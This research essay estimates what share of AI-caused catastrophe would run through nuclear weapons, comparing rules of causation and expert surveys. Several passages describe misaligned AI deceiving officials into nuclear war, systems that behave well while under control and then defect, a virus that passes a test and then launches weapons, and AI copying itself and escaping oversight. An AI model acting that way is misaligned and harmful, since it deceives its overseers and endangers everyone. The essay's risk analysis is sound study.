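# Estimating how much of the risk of AI catastrophe runs through nuclear weapons

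## The question and the ways AI could lead to nuclear use

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe in several ways, and in some of them the deaths would come from nuclear weapons. Forecasters have estimated the risks from AI and from nuclear war, but very few have estimated the overlap. If AI causes a catastrophe, how likely is it to do so through the use of nuclear weapons?

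The share of AI risk that runs through nuclear weapons matters to a funder choosing between alignment work and nuclear-specific work. Alignment work is technical research meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nuclear-specific work covers nuclear forces, command, warning, crisis communication and arms control. If much of the danger from AI passes through nuclear weapons, a better hotline between two capitals also reduces AI risk, and some of that risk may remain even if alignment succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophic risks from AI and argue that solving alignment removes only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. Two states can go to war over who gets powerful AI first even when every system does what its owners want. If little of the danger from AI passes through nuclear weapons, the case for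 funding nuclear-specific work rests mostly on nuclear dangers unrelated to AI.

Researchers have a plainer reason. Anyone who adds an estimate of AI risk to an estimate of nuclear risk counts the overlap twice.

### Terms

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With a world population a little above eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead set the threshold at 100 million deaths, or something of comparable moral weight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, sets it at roughly 10% of the world's people affected, though not necessarily killed, with recovery still possible. A war that killed 200 million people would count as a catastrophe under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition but not under the one used here, so forecasts that use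 different thresholds do not measure the same thing.

Extinction is the end of humanity, though a large 2022 forecasting tournament also counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe is broader. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covers both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify even without mass death.

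The quantity to estimate is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. House fires are rare, but a fire that does break out may well have started in the kitchen, and the second fact is independent of the first. In the same way the nuclear share, written *s*, supposes that AI has caused a catastrophe and asks how likely it is to have run through nuclear use:

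*s* = P(nuclear given AI-caused)

The share *s* can be high even if the chance of any catastrophe is very low. It can also differ greatly from the reverse share, *r* = P(AI-caused given nuclear), which is the probability that a nuclear catastrophe, if one happens, was caused by AI. In the same way, most people with malaria have a fever, even though most fevers have other causes.

No AI-caused catastrophe has ever happened, so estimates of *s* have to rely on judgment rather than historical records. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for numerical probabilities under a set procedure, often with a chance to see one another's reasons and revise. Some studies also ask superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. It is uncertain how well that skill carries over to catastrophes decades away. Such studies usually publish the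 median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. A single participant who thinks disaster almost certain can raise the average substantially but barely changes the median.

### Nuclear weapons today

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These are outside estimates, and they have become harder to check because New START, the treaty that obliged the United States and Russia to declare their strategic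 deployments, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

High alert makes launch on warning possible. This means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land, so that the missiles are not destroyed on the ground. (American officials tend to speak of launch under attack, which usually implies firmer confirmation that the attack is real.) *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) explains that only the president can order nuclear use in the United States. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, the president would have at most twelve minutes to decide after a Russian missile launch. The order then goes out within minutes, and Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can cancel it if the alarm turns out to be false. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of the debate, defenders of the policy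 reply that American forces can survive a first strike and that nothing requires a president to launch on a warning. The time pressure is therefore partly a choice, though a president in a crisis may not feel it that way.

The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million people, well under a tenth of humanity, so even a war that killed all of them would not meet the 10% rule unless it also killed great numbers elsewhere. Whether a nuclear war would meet the rule therefore depends largely on nuclear winter. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress requested, describes how a nuclear winter could happen. Detonations set cities on fire, and the fires may merge into firestorms whose hot air carries soot upwards. Soot that stays in the lower atmosphere washes out within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the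 stratosphere can stay for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the surface and reducing harvests in countries that took no part in the war.

Each link in the chain is uncertain, and the uncertainties accumulate. Nobody knows how many weapons the two sides would fire, how much of a modern city would burn or how high the soot would rise. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist. The largest of the Academies' four reference scenarios uses 2,000 warheads, and the smallest uses one. The committee ran no climate model of its own and did not assign an outcome to any scenario. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as divided. It is even harder to say whether such a war could end humanity.

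### Nuclear routes

A nuclear route is a sequence of events in which AI leads to catastrophe through the use of nuclear weapons. Five kinds of nuclear route recur in the literature.

AI could cause error or haste in nuclear warning and command. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) cites the incident and explains that a model given unfamiliar or doctored data can produce a false alarm, that its users may be unable to trace the cause, and that people under time pressure tend to defer to machines. Speed is a danger even when the output is correct. If both sides process information faster, each expects the other to act faster, and no time is left to cross-check or make a telephone call. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and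 Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a panellist's point at an expert meeting that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time.

The size of this danger depends on what the AI is used for. Participants at that meeting sorted the possible uses into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to advice for the president and the direction of forces. They considered research one of the less risky uses and decision support a potentially extreme risk. They also thought some uses, such as better analysis of surveillance data, could make nuclear accidents less likely. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that analysts assume its role is mainly in support functions such as predictive maintenance and training simulators. That could change as the United States replaces much of its command network, which by some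 estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) consists of 250 separate systems.

AI could also lead to nuclear use by weakening deterrence. Nuclear states deter one another because each expects to be able to retaliate after a first strike, and submarines and mobile launchers protect that ability by being hard to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI-based intelligence could locate them, and that fast autonomous weapons could knock out warheads or command posts. A state with these capabilities might strike first with less fear of retaliation. The threatened state would have reason to keep its weapons closer to launch, to treat ambiguous signs as an attack, and to use its weapons before it loses them. These pressures may arise even if the technology doesn't work, as long as a state believes the other side can find its submarines.

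States might also fight a war to stop a rival from gaining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Some strategists expect AGI to give its owner the power to dominate everyone else. A state that expects to come second therefore has a motive to attack while it still can, particularly if the leading state cannot credibly promise restraint, and war could come before anyone has built AGI. It might start with sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre and escalate to nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if leaders think progress will be gradual and easy to copy, the contest may look like ordinary technological competition, without the pressure to move first.

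People could use AI to obtain nuclear weapons or to get someone else to fire theirs. Obtaining them looks difficult because bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which software cannot supply. The Federation considers AI unlikely to enable non-state groups to build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. It worries more about "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Those could cause panic and lasting economic damage, but they are not nuclear weapons and would kill far too few people to count as a global catastrophe. A war between states could kill enough people to qualify. A group might try to trigger one by forging evidence of an attack or corrupting a warning system's data during a crisis, when leaders already expect the worst.

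Finally, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could provoke or carry out nuclear use. The usual argument is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals may come into conflict with the people who could switch it off. The Federation compares such a system to an insider with valid credentials. Without an army of its own, it could alter what officials see or persuade them, and so might lead two states to fire at each other. To launch weapons itself, it would need a state to have handed launch functions to software, or a way into heavily protected networks. It might not choose this means, however, because AI systems run on electric power and communications networks that a large nuclear war would wreck. A system whose goals required it to keep running would do better to avoid such a war, at least until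 it could manage without human industry.

### Routes that need no nuclear weapons

Grey and Segerie divide AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment, and systemic effects that no single actor intends. All three can lead to catastrophe without the use of nuclear weapons. Engineered disease is the clearest example. AI tools could help someone choose a pathogen and modify it to spread more easily or evade immunity, although obtaining the laboratory skills and materials remains a serious obstacle. Once released, a contagious agent multiplies by itself, whereas a nuclear war on the scale of the Academies' largest scenario takes some 2,000 detonations, and leaders can stop partway.

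Loss of control need not involve nuclear weapons either. In the fast version, AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next, until humans can no longer oversee them. An uncontrolled system might then acquire money and computing power, copy itself across networks and attack infrastructure. In the gradual version, governments, firms and armies hand over one decision after another to AI until people no longer have real influence over the institutions that govern them. Loss of control might kill nobody, so it could be an existential catastrophe without being a global catastrophe under the 10% rule. The nuclear share of the risk therefore depends on which kind of catastrophe is being considered. It cannot be estimated by counting scenarios, because one likely route can carry more risk than five unlikely ones.

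The two groups of routes also overlap. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat present-day AI as a risk factor, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push the combatants towards nuclear or biological weapons. An AI-designed epidemic might look like a foreign attack and provoke a nuclear response. Classifying such cases requires a rule about causation, such as the but-for test, which counts AI as a cause only if the catastrophe would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without it.

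## Deciding which catastrophes count as both AI-caused and nuclear

Anyone estimating the nuclear share of AI catastrophes first has to choose a rule about causation. Suppose an AI warning system reports missiles that do not exist, a president orders a launch, and the nuclear winter that follows starves a billion people. Some rules count this as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear catastrophe. Other rules allow only one category per catastrophe, which makes the nuclear share of AI catastrophes zero however often such wars happen.

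### How the 2022 tournament worded its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. They forecast nuclear risk and AI risk in separate questions.

For the nuclear question, participants gave the probability that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would cause enough deaths to meet the 10% rule by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The organisers reproduce the question in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

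Under the fine print, nuclear weapons could be either the direct cause of the deaths, as when a blast kills people, or the proximate cause. Lawyers use "proximate" for a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it, but the organisers based their use of the word on the but-for test, under which nuclear weapons are a cause if the deaths would not have happened without them. They required nuclear weapons to be substantially involved within the year before the event. Deaths from nuclear winter counted too, so the answer was yes even if the explosions killed fewer than 10% of humanity and the winter brought the total above that threshold.

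The organisers also suggested applying the test by imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work. If the catastrophe would have been almost as likely anyway, nuclear weapons did not cause it. A panel of experts would settle cases on which reasonable people disagreed.

All of this concerns what killed people, regardless of who started the war. A nuclear war that began with an AI error counts the same as one that began with a border dispute.

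Hadshar reproduces the AI extinction question, in which the organisers asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction" as the tournament defined it. For AI catastrophe, they used the same 10% threshold as in the nuclear question. Causing deaths can include causing them with nuclear weapons, and some participants clearly read it that way. Hadshar lists nuclear weapons among the mechanisms forecasters proposed for AI catastrophe, alongside bioweapons and attacks on supply chains. One team worried that armed forces would use AI in strategic planning without understanding it well. Another imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, passes a test of its ability to start a nuclear war, and then starts a real one.

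If either war killed enough people, it would also count under the nuclear question. One event could therefore count under both questions, provided the judges applied a but-for test to AI like the one they applied to nuclear weapons. The organisers asked for the total risk from all causes in a separate question, which avoids counting such an event twice.

Although the wording allowed the overlap, the participants may have treated it inconsistently in their two answers. The background material for the nuclear question listed earlier forecasts of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism but none of wars that AI might start. Someone who thought about nuclear weapons while forecasting AI risk could easily have forgotten AI while forecasting nuclear risk.

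### Three rules for assigning a cause

Under the **but-for rule**, the categories overlap because AI and nuclear weapons can both be necessary for the same deaths, just as a fire can require both a dropped match and a dry forest. This is the most useful of the three rules for estimating *s*, but it leaves some hard cases.

Some nuclear wars are hard to classify because AI only made them more likely. Suppose that in a certain kind of crisis the chance of nuclear war is 30% without AI and 60% with it. With AI, 100 such crises would lead to about 60 wars, about 30 of which would have happened anyway (assuming AI never prevents one). Under the tournament's test, applied to AI, none of the 60 would count as AI-caused, because a 30% chance of war without AI is far from "extremely unlikely". To include AI's contribution, an estimator could attribute half of them to AI instead. The choice matters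 most if AI mainly makes dangerous crises worse without creating them.

Wars that start from fear of AI are also hard to classify, because they can happen without any AI system doing anything. If a state bombs a rival's laboratory because it expects the rival to build AGI, the war would not have happened without the rival's project, so AI counts as a cause under the but-for test. But the organisers suggest imagining an unexpected failure, and if the project had failed without the attacker finding out, the attacker would still have bombed the laboratory. By that test, AI was not the cause. The same problem arises when a state wrongly believes that an adversary's AI can find its submarines. It seems sensible to count these wars as AI-caused, since competition over AI produced them, but the estimator should state that choice openly.

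The one-year window could also exclude catastrophes that AI helped cause more slowly. It excludes very few nuclear ones, because a war's first deaths come soon after it starts. Suppose an AI system helps a state design a new class of missile, and six years later the missile's deployment provokes a war. The AI's work would come too early to count, unless AI was also substantially involved in the final year. An estimator who wants to count every nuclear route should drop or lengthen the window for AI.

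The **single-cause rule** puts each catastrophe in only one category, according to its main cause. Tables of global risks often use this rule, with AI in one row and nuclear war in another, so that the rows add up to a total. A nuclear war started by AI then can't count as both AI-caused and nuclear, which makes *s* zero by definition, however dangerous the nuclear routes are.

An estimator can keep the tidy rows and avoid this result by asking what set off each catastrophe and what killed people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish the initiating failure from the way harm spreads and from the final outcome, and they argue that evidence for one step does not establish the whole pathway. An article in Scientific American uses the phrase "an AI-initiated nuclear Armageddon", which gives both the origin and the weapon. With both answers for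 each catastrophe, an estimator can count the AI-initiated ones and then see how many of them were nuclear.

A forecasting question about AI can also be narrower than the but-for rule. Hadshar cites a forecast from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, about a catastrophe due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". That wording probably covers a war started by a warning system's false alarm, but not a preventive war over a laboratory whose AI worked perfectly. The forecast may therefore leave out some of the wars an estimator most wants to include.

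The **avoidability rule** is far broader. It counts an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes catastrophes that AI causes directly, catastrophes that would not have happened without it, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used this rule in a 2020 survey, published in 2021, that asked AI safety and governance researchers to divide the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophe among several scenarios.

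A reader of the published results objected that the definition includes some surprising cases. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year, which an aligned AGI would have prevented, causes an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe counts as due to AI, even though AI played no part in it, because different decisions about AI would have avoided it. The researchers who ran the survey replied that they had meant to include such cases, but conceded that respondents might not have understood this and that the instructions should have made it clear.

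Another reader thought including them was a mistake, because it combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little. The authors answered that in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. The reader pointed out that the remedies are nearly opposite, since one might mean stopping research and the other funding more of it. The authors agreed that their results could not settle what anyone should do, and said they had only wanted to learn what respondents thought would go wrong.

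The definition is defensible for that purpose, but it suits the present question badly. A funder needs to know whether an extra dollar should go to safer AI or to safer nuclear forces, and a war that AI merely failed to prevent gives no reason to think that AI systems are dangerous. The rule also requires a second forecast of what a well-built AI could have done. Someone who expects aligned AGI to end all wars would count nearly every later nuclear catastrophe as due to AI, while someone who expects it to have little influence over governments would count far fewer. The two could therefore disagree about *s* even if they agreed completely about how wars start.

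The survey's own war scenario was narrower than its general definition. It required that no catastrophe would have occurred without developments in AI (a but-for condition) and that deliberate human actions were the proximate cause. A war that AGI would have prevented, had it existed, meets the general definition but not the description of that scenario. A respondent who noticed this would have had to put such a war under "other scenarios". The authors later acknowledged that the survey had limitations, particularly over whether its scenarios were mutually exclusive.

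### Five wars under the three rules

The table applies the rules to five imagined wars. Each one kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, mostly through nuclear weapons and nuclear winter. Clarke and colleagues wrote their rule for existential catastrophes, but the table extends it to global catastrophes so that all three rules cover the same events.

| Case | But-for rule | Single-cause rule | Avoidability rule |
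|---|---|---|---|
| An AI warning system raises a false alarm and a state launches | Both AI-caused and nuclear | AI if the estimator goes by the first error, nuclear if by the weapon | Both |
| A state strikes a rival's AI project and the war escalates | Both, if fear of AI counts | Probably nuclear, since people chose to attack | Both |
| A misaligned AI provokes two states into war | Both | Probably AI | Both |
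| AI speeds up targeting in a war that would have happened anyway | Nuclear only | Nuclear | Nuclear, and also AI-caused if better decisions about AI would have prevented the war |
| AI plays no role | Nuclear only | Nuclear | Nuclear, and also AI-caused if a well-built AI would have prevented the war |

Small changes in the facts can move a case from one cell to another. False alarms can happen without AI, as the Soviet satellite error of 1983 showed. If an older system would have raised the same alarm and the same people would have believed it, AI is not a but-for cause of the first war.

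The targeting case depends on when and how the software mattered. If faster targeting gave one side the confidence to strike first, AI was one of the causes of the war. AI could also be a but-for cause of the catastrophe without being a cause of the war. Suppose the war would have killed 8% of humanity with slower targeting and 12% with faster targeting. The war would have happened either way, but without AI it would have stayed below the 10% threshold.

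A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose AI could also cause seven catastrophes without nuclear weapons, and that these seven and the five wars are all equally likely. Under the but-for rule, ten of the twelve catastrophes count as AI-caused, the seven plus the first three wars. Three of those ten are nuclear, so *s* is 30%. Under the single-cause rule, *s* is zero.

An optimist about AI might think that better decisions would have prevented the last two wars as well. Under the avoidability rule, five of twelve AI-caused catastrophes would then be nuclear, making *s* about 42%. But the optimist should also count other disasters that good AI would have prevented. If these include eight equally likely catastrophes that involved neither AI nor nuclear weapons, such as natural pandemics, the total rises to twenty and *s* falls to 25%. A broader definition of "AI-caused"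 can therefore raise or lower the nuclear share, depending on which catastrophes it adds.

From here on, both "AI-caused" and "nuclear" have their but-for meanings unless the text says otherwise.

### The nuclear share and the reverse share

With the rule fixed, the nuclear share *s* is exactly defined as the fraction of all AI catastrophes that are also nuclear, and the reverse share *r* as the fraction of all nuclear catastrophes that are also AI-caused.

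Write P(both) for the probability of a catastrophe that is AI-caused and nuclear at once. By the definition of conditional probability:

*s* = P(both) / P(AI catastrophe)

*r* = P(both) / P(nuclear catastrophe)

Multiplying each equation by its denominator gives two expressions for P(both), which must be equal:

*s* × P(AI catastrophe) = *r* × P(nuclear catastrophe)

The identity holds only if both sides use the same period, death threshold and rule of causation. An AI forecast for 2070, for example, can't be combined with a nuclear forecast for 2100. The AI catastrophe and the nuclear catastrophe must also be the same event. If an AI-designed disease killed a billion people in 2060 and an unrelated nuclear war killed another billion in 2080, both kinds of catastrophe would have happened this century, but the AI catastrophe would not have run through nuclear weapons.

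Suppose that in 1,000 possible futures, AI causes a catastrophe in 100 and a nuclear catastrophe happens in 20. In 10 futures, the two are the same event. Then *s*, the share of AI catastrophes that are nuclear, is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and *r*, the share of nuclear catastrophes that AI causes, is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

A funder who confuses these numbers could make a bad decision, expecting a perfect safeguard against nuclear use to halve the danger from AI because AI is behind half of the nuclear danger. In this example, the safeguard would prevent at most 10 of the 100 AI catastrophes, and fewer if some of those 10 would then have happened in another way. The 50% figure is more important to someone who works on nuclear war, since it means that half of the problem now comes from AI.

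Rearranging the identity shows how far apart the two shares can be:

*s* = *r* × P(nuclear catastrophe) / P(AI catastrophe)

The two shares are equal only if there is no overlap or if the two kinds of catastrophe are equally likely. A second forecaster might agree that 20 futures in 1,000 contain a nuclear catastrophe and that AI causes half of them, but expect an AI catastrophe in only 20 futures instead of 100. For this forecaster, *s* is 50%. The two forecasters agree about nuclear war, but their nuclear shares differ by a factor of five because the first expects AI to cause a non-nuclear catastrophe in many more futures.

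Expertise makes the confusion more likely. A specialist in nuclear command who is asked about AI will naturally think about how a nuclear war might begin and how often AI would be involved, which is a judgment about *r*. An AI safety researcher who is asked about nuclear weapons is more likely to start from an AI catastrophe and consider how people would die, which is a judgment about *s*. The average of their answers would have no clear meaning. An interviewer can prevent this by first asking both experts to suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe, then asking about nuclear use.

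Claims that AI raises the risk of nuclear war are also closer to *r* than to *s*, but they do not give *r* directly. They describe a net change, which understates the share of the risk that AI causes whenever AI also prevents some wars, as it may do through better analysis of surveillance data. Suppose the risk of nuclear catastrophe over some period would be 4% without AI and is 5% with it. The net increase is one-fifth of the total risk. But if AI removes half a percentage point of risk by preventing some wars and adds one and a half points by causing others, *r* is 1.5 divided by 5, or 30%.

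Correlations between forecasters' estimates don't show how much AI risk and nuclear risk overlap, either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapon use. But someone who is pessimistic about the century will give high figures for both, even if they believe AI will never contribute to a nuclear war.

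## Surveys that ask experts to divide AI risk among scenarios

The survey that used the avoidability rule provides the most direct evidence on the nuclear share. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had probably happened.

Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. This group's median answer was about 10%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The conditional question avoids that disagreement by asking respondents to assume that a catastrophe has occurred.

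### The six options

Respondents gave probabilities for "other" and for five named scenarios, three of which involve misaligned AI. In "superintelligence", a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. In another, described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems behave well as long as that keeps them in charge of important resources. When something disrupts human control, they stop behaving well, and humanity dies out or permanently loses all influence over the future.

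Christiano also described the third scenario, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about. The blog post gives the example of a police robot that lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report. As such systems take over more of society, people permanently lose some of their influence. Respondents had to exclude cases where either of the other two misalignment scenarios also happened.

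"War" meant a war between humans, made worse by developments in AI, that causes an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe had to be one that would not have happened without those developments, and its proximate cause had to be deliberate human action, "such as the use of AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons". Nuclear weapons were therefore one example among several.

"Misuse" covered catastrophes that one or more people or groups caused by intentionally misusing AI. Misuse during a war that would not have occurred without AI counted as "war" instead.

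### What the respondents answered

No scenario stood out. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because a few people gave very high figures.

The medians are awkward to work with because they add up to at most 82.5%, not 100%. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin adds the medians for war, misuse and "other" and concludes that these three covered around 40% of the probability. But Clarke and colleagues also calculated each person's total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios, and the median total was 50%. If each person's answers added up to 100%, the median total for war, misuse and "other" was also 50%. The means are a better starting point for any calculation that needs a total.

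Although the averages were similar, individual respondents considered some scenarios more likely than others. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points wide, depending on the scenario. For superintelligence, it ran from 5% to 20%.

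The respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had picked their answers at random and 6 meant that they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die.

The answers also varied a little with people's jobs. According to the blog post, people in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about misalignment. Judging from a graph, the difference was perhaps 10% against 15%. A survey sent to more policy people might therefore have produced a higher average for war.

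### Why the war figure is neither a ceiling nor a floor

The mean for war, between 15% and 18%, is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the nuclear share. The nuclear share could be lower, because not every war is nuclear, or higher, because nuclear weapons could be used in other scenarios.

An AI-driven war could end in existential catastrophe without nuclear use. Martin, who built on the survey's data, lists engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nanotechnology and space-based weapons among the ways such a war could kill, next to a nuclear war that AI monitoring provokes. He considers bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying weapons in the near term and puts advanced nuclear arms in the long term. (His ratings of the scenarios rest on "initial intuition and judgement", as he says himself.)

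Some of these wars would be hard to classify even with full knowledge. In one of Martin's stories, China invades Taiwan and the war that follows involves lethal bioweapons, drone swarms and futuristic nuclear weapons. Under the but-for test, that catastrophe is nuclear only if the diseases and drones would not have caused it without the nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons could also be used in the other scenarios. The blog post's account of influence-seeking AI mentions a system that controls nuclear weapons and switches to its real goal. A respondent who imagined this would have put the probability under misalignment, so it wouldn't raise the war figure. The same goes for a hostile superintelligence that tricks two states into firing nuclear weapons at each other. It is unclear from the wording whether a nuclear war would count as misuse or war if a terrorist group set it off by using AI to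 forge evidence of an attack.

Accidents are the hardest scenarios to classify. If an automated command system launched missiles by mistake, no human would have acted deliberately, so the case would fail the survey's conditions for "war" and probably belong under "other". Yet Martin, who says he kept the survey's war category unchanged, includes in it automated systems that miscalculate and cause unintended escalation. Some respondents may have interpreted the category the same way.

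Martin also read everything that respondents wrote about "other", the option with the highest probability. The themes he reports are failures between automated systems, fragile infrastructure, the slow erosion of values and institutions, and bureaucracies that AI runs without human oversight. None of these is mainly about nuclear weapons, but a failure between automated systems could happen in a nuclear warning network.

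### From scenario figures to a nuclear share

The survey figures can still produce a nuclear share if an estimator adds the missing numbers. For each scenario, the estimator needs the fraction of catastrophes that would not have happened without nuclear weapons. The nuclear share is then the sum, over all the scenarios, of each scenario's probability multiplied by its nuclear fraction:

*s* = Σ P(scenario given AI-caused) × P(nuclear given scenario)

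The calculation requires each catastrophe to fall into exactly one scenario. The table uses 15% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". These figures fit the published means and add up to 100%. The nuclear fractions are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Probability, given an AI-caused existential catastrophe | Assumed nuclear fraction | Contribution to *s*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
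| Superintelligence | 15% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Influence-seeking AI | 15% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| War | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Misuse | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Other | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 13 |

On these assumptions *s* is 13%, and more than half of it comes from war. Even with the same survey answers, the result depends heavily on the invented column. If only a fifth of the wars are nuclear and none of the other scenarios are, *s* falls to 3%. If four-fifths of the wars are nuclear, along with a fifth of every other scenario except easy-to-measure goals, *s* rises to 26%.

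Disagreement among the respondents matters about as much. With the fractions in the table, *s* is about 37% for a respondent who gives war 70% and splits the rest equally among the other five options, but 6% for one who gives war nothing and splits everything equally among those five.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because people who expect war may also expect it to be nuclear. Suppose one respondent assigns war a 30% probability and thinks 80% of such wars would be nuclear, while another assigns it 0% but would put the nuclear fraction at 20%. War contributes 24 percentage points to the first respondent's *s* and none to the second's, an average of 12. Multiplying the average probability (15%) by the average nuclear fraction (50%) gives only 7.5. To avoid this error, a survey has to collect both numbers from each respondent.

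The 13% is also a share of existential catastrophes, not of global ones. The 10% rule would exclude catastrophes that kill nobody, probably including many that result from easy-to-measure goals. It would also add nuclear wars that killed a billion people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Both changes would raise the share, though the rule would also add engineered epidemics that killed on the same scale, which would lower it.

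### Surveys since 2020

Respondents answered the survey in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and while New START still limited American and Russian deployments. Their views were already changing, since 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. No repeat of the survey seems to have been published, so its figures are best read as a record of what one community thought at the time.

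Later work offers scattered evidence about mechanisms. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people expect the danger to come from rogue AI, when it could come from slow structural harms, including autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. This answer describes something close to a nuclear route but gives no probability for it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a similar exercise with language models as respondents. The prompts define malicious use (with bioterrorism, propaganda and surveillance as examples) and organisational accidents without mentioning nuclear weapons. The models' answers are also not independent expert judgments, because the models learned from text in which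 people discuss these same risks.

#### The survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed those due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. They estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Disempowerment here roughly means that people survive but lose control of their future. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the estimates lay between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

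The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war unrelated to AI would count if it ended humanity. It also combined extinction and disempowerment, which are very different outcomes. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

Another respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and put most of their probability on the later effects of technological progress, giving nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation as the example. This reverses the order in most accounts, where the war causes the collapse. If AI caused the collapse, the route would count towards *s* even if no AI system had any control over nuclear weapons. But the respondent wrote of technology in general and gave no separate figure for AI, so the comment shows little more than that at least one person in the field takes such a route seriously.

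The organisers also asked where the field should put more effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, while on average the group slightly favoured less work on takeovers by misaligned AI. These answers don't measure how attendees would divide the risk, because someone may want more work on a smaller danger that few people are tackling. A reader objected that the attendees largely shared one outlook and that widely read memos had promoted work on human takeovers. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

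The group defined AGI as a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, and their median date for a 50% chance of it was 2033. If that is about right, the nuclear share of the risk will depend on arsenals much like today's.

#### The MIT Delphi study

The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements anonymously over several rounds. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new AI-specific precautions,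 and once assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective ones.

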